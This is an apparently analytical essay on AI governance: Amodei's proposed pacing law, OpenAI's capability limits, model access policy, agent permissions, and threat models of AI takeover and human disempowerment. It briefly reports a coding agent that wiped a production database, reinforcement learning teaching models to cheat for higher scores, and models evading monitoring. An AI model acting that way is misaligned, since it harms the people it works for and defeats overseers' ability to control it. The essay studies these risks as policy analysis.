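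*Who's in Charge?* measures disempowerment in single conversations but also suggests how it could spread. People will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent AI agents. If those teams work faster but express values that people working without AI would not, important work could gradually stop reflecting what people want, even while humans still sign off on it. Researchers could test this by comparing the teams' decisions with those of people working without AI. That is feasible now but will get harder as fewer people work without AI.

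Any single score for humanity's influence also does not show who has it, so a society in which ten people decide everything could score quite well. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that their own scale does not show how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest.

Better AI makes all this harder to measure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that errors are harder to spot when AI's output is more convincing, and that regulators cannot act on overreliance without precise metrics. Fujimoto and Benz worry that military control could shrink so subtly that nobody notices until it is gone, and suggest following the same systems over many years. This is a reason to start keeping records early, while there are still people doing the same work to compare the machines with.

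### Slowing AI development

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he says that investing in safety is no longer enough, and that capabilities must advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he proposes a law. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states might get ahead, that the benefits of AI are great, and that companies can build it safely.

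His law would cover only the companies with the most advanced models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language report, sets out its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
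- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- A much more capable model could not help to build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
- Beyond certain capability thresholds, companies could go further only if safety had improved to match. Amodei gives no values for the thresholds.

The waiting period is the most original part. Suppose one generation of AI takes 120 days to build and each generation halves the time needed for the next. The gaps shrink to 60, 30 and 15 days, and in theory there is no limit to how many generations fit into eight months. If each model helps build the next, a 75-day wait limits them to about five generations a year, however capable they are. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic has adopted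 a 14-day wait, which would allow 26 generations a year.

A company could weaken the rule by improving its AI in many small steps, so that no system is "much more capable" than the last, or by describing ordinary research as safety work. Boaz Barak notes that the two kinds of research are hard to tell apart.

The drawbacks are delays to useful things such as medicines and the risk of losing ground to rivals. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and The Straits Times reports that the extra effort on security helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Fixing them was worth the delay, though it is slightly alarming that there were so many.

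Thezvi's blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* supports much of the plan but doubts that it would effectively constrain companies. A company could write a risk report that met the rules and revealed little. Evaluators inside the companies already get less access than employees do, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, wants to go much further and ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

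In September, Congress was considering several milder bills, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep a way to shut down their systems, which would help against a takeover but do little about dependence.

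### OpenAI's limits

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published their own plan a few hours after Amodei's. *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding, so their plan is relevant to the handover argument as well as to takeover.

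Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei would leave these decisions to the law, while OpenAI relies on agreement between companies. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and a voluntary agreement offers little protection against a company that won't accept that disadvantage.

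OpenAI would set the limits mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word one chance in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the data OpenAI has shared but objects that the measure takes no account of reinforcement learning. This is the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so he is criticising a competitor, but the figures support him. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese-language report, gives his comparison of OpenAI's models on training loss, which rises and falls with perplexity, and on a general index of capability:

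| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. It might also push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to cheat for higher scores. Limits on computing power have a similar weakness. Kaplan says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, so a law with that threshold would not have covered them. He prefers to combine several measures, including direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. This seems sensible because companies would find it harder to game five measures than one.

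Neither plan does much about the other pressures. If frontier development slowed, armies could still delegate more to the models they already have. Amodei also wants the US to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, which are part of what divides the blocs. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, a reprinted Financial Times column, reports the historian Niall Ferguson's view that competition among American companies cannot be controlled without a US–China agreement. The columnist favours a treaty but expects the attempt to fail.

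### Restricting a model or releasing it

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak argues that many remedies for one danger make another worse. Restricting access to AI lowers the risk of misuse by outsiders but concentrates power, and wide access does the reverse. For example, if a company's new model could help a trained biologist make a dangerous virus and the government let only approved organisations use it, outsiders would find it harder to misuse the model, but those organisations would gain power that others lack.

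With access limited to approved users, terrorists have to steal the model or wait for a similar one. This leaves time to build better defences, but only until a developer publishes an equally capable model that anyone can download. Meanwhile the approved users, probably the company itself, large firms and the security services, can get advice that nobody else can. If they misuse the model, or if it misbehaves, few outsiders could notice. Barak considers such closed settings among the riskiest places to use AI, because failures there can go unnoticed.

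The company could instead release the model to everyone, train it to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how people use it. Barak gives the example of a North Korean intelligence officer trying to misuse the model. If the worst that can happen is a refusal, the officer may as well keep trying. If one request in a hundred gets past the refusals, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of success. But if each attempt also carries a 10 per cent chance of detection, and detection ends the project, the officer's chance of succeeding before being caught is only about 9 per cent. Monitoring reduces users' privacy, and Barak would limit this by having AI systems read the conversations under strict rules about what they may report. Monitoring no longer works once people can run the model on their own computers.

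Barak works for OpenAI, which makes money from releasing models widely, though he writes in a personal capacity. His argument that a model safe enough for national security should be safe enough for the public is also a little hasty. As he partly concedes, a hundred vetted analysts include far fewer would-be poisoners than a billion customers do.

There are usually options between releasing a model to everyone and reserving it for a chosen few. A government could withhold only the model's help with dangerous biology, have the restriction expire on a set date unless parliament renews it, and give courts, auditors and parliamentary committees the same access as the security services. Medical researchers would lose some useful help, and a patient terrorist might still get some, but this would leave much less power in a few hands than a general ban on release.

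### Cheaper places to cut the path

The obvious measure for armies is an agreement to keep people involved in decisions. Washington and Beijing have so far only made declarations of this kind. An agreement would mean more if it set a number, such as a minimum time for reviewing a target or a minimum score for reviewers on catching errors planted to test them. Such a rule would slow armies somewhat in war, and neither side could easily check whether the other was following it. But each could adopt it alone, because an army benefits from catching its own mistakes whatever its enemy does.

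Stix and colleagues recommend limiting what AI systems can do, whatever their goals. An operator would check where a system works, which tools it has and what it may do with them, then remove every permission the task does not require. The coding agent that wiped a production database could not have done so without permission to delete it. Restricted agents are less useful and need more human approvals, so companies in a hurry will be tempted to skip the restrictions. Stix and colleagues also want emergency plans, because a well-aligned system can still malfunction.

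On income, *Position* (2026) argues for a token tax, a tax on AI use named after the small units of text that models process. It bases its argument on rentier states, which it says leave most of their citizens in abject poverty. That is badly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens lack political power, not money. But the paper is right that people should get such a tax passed while governments still need them. The tax would make useful AI more expensive without restoring people's leverage. It would also worsen one of the warning signs by increasing the share of government revenue that comes from AI. Putting the money in a citizen-owned fund, with payments that a government cannot cut without a referendum, might help with that.

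As Barak argues, oversight bodies need their own AI. They also need staff who understand it and a legal right to see the records. The main drawback is that officials would have to share secrets with people whose job is to criticise them.

Keeping some manual capacity is probably the most cost-effective safeguard. In the earlier example of the automated tax office, the country could keep 3,500 trained assessors indefinitely for $280 million a year. If it had to switch the AI off after 30 years, it would lose about $52 billion in revenue instead of $196 billion. The assessors would justify their cost if the chance of such an emergency were more than about 0.2 per cent a year. They would need to assess real returns, though, to keep their skills.

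### Whether talk of catastrophe does harm

Some scholars think warnings like these are part of the problem. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, selected from 233 search results in two academic databases. They found that many papers treat AI as an independent agent that keeps getting more capable, and that almost none discuss the chips, money, companies and politics that AI depends on. They argue that authors gain unearned authority by giving precise-looking probabilities.

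They also say this talk has already influenced politics, as when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction in 2023. Attention is limited, so a politician who worries about superintelligence may have less time for the power of large technology companies or for police use of AI against vulnerable groups. The companies may even benefit, because warnings about extinction make their products sound impressive to investors.

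This criticism has some merit. The first charge applies less to the compound scenario than to most, because the scenario is largely about trade, jobs and who owns the machines. The second applies fully, since the scenario's two most important probabilities are guesses. The claim about interests is harder to assess. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators, and strict rules can protect companies that are already ahead. But he is asking for a law that would let officials block his own company's products.

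The review by Bareis and colleagues is limited because they searched the databases in September 2024, before AI agents broke into real companies' systems, and left out the preprints, books and blogs where most of the debate happens. They also write that ties between Donald Trump's circle and technology billionaires have moved existential risk to the centre of American policy, but in September 2026 Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

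Ignoring a real risk also does harm, which people cannot undo if the loss of control is permanent. A society that responds to a false alarm wastes attention, but it can notice the mistake and move on. This reasoning would also support preparing for any disaster someone could describe, so it does not justify every alarm. A clear account of what would count as losing control would reduce both false alarms and missed warnings. Bareis and colleagues want governments to look now at problems such as concentrated corporate power and dependence on privately owned systems, and many of these problems are also on the path to subjugation.

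### What to do if the scenario is unlikely

Suppose a measure costs *C*, brings ordinary benefits worth *B*, and cuts the probability of subjugation, *p*, by a fraction *r*. If avoiding subjugation is worth *V*, the measure is worth buying when

*B* + *prV* > *C*.

If *B* is larger than *C*, the probability does not matter, and even a complete sceptic about AI rule could support the measure. Drills in which essential services run without AI probably meet this condition, because hospitals and power companies also face cyberattacks, storms and suppliers who withdraw a product overnight, as Anthropic had to in June 2026. Planted errors in military review, narrow permissions for AI agents and end dates on emergency powers probably meet it too.

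A long pause in AI development that cost $1 trillion in lost benefits and halved the probability of a $100 trillion loss would be worthwhile only if that probability were above 2 per cent. The illustrative estimates for the compound scenario ranged from 0.7 to 3.6 per cent, so they don't show whether such a pause would be justified. A pause might also prevent other disasters, which would lower the threshold, or give a rival time to take the lead, which would raise it. A permanent ban on superintelligence needs a stronger case because it gives up the benefits for good.

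Amodei's waiting period and compulsory audits fall somewhere in between. They would cause delays of weeks, not years, and would catch ordinary faults as well as dangerous ones, so a fairly small probability is enough to justify them. Research on how to verify a pause is one of the less burdensome measures, even for people who oppose pausing. Barak is wary of a pause but wants that research done, because governments that decide they need a pause quickly will have no time to develop the inspections.
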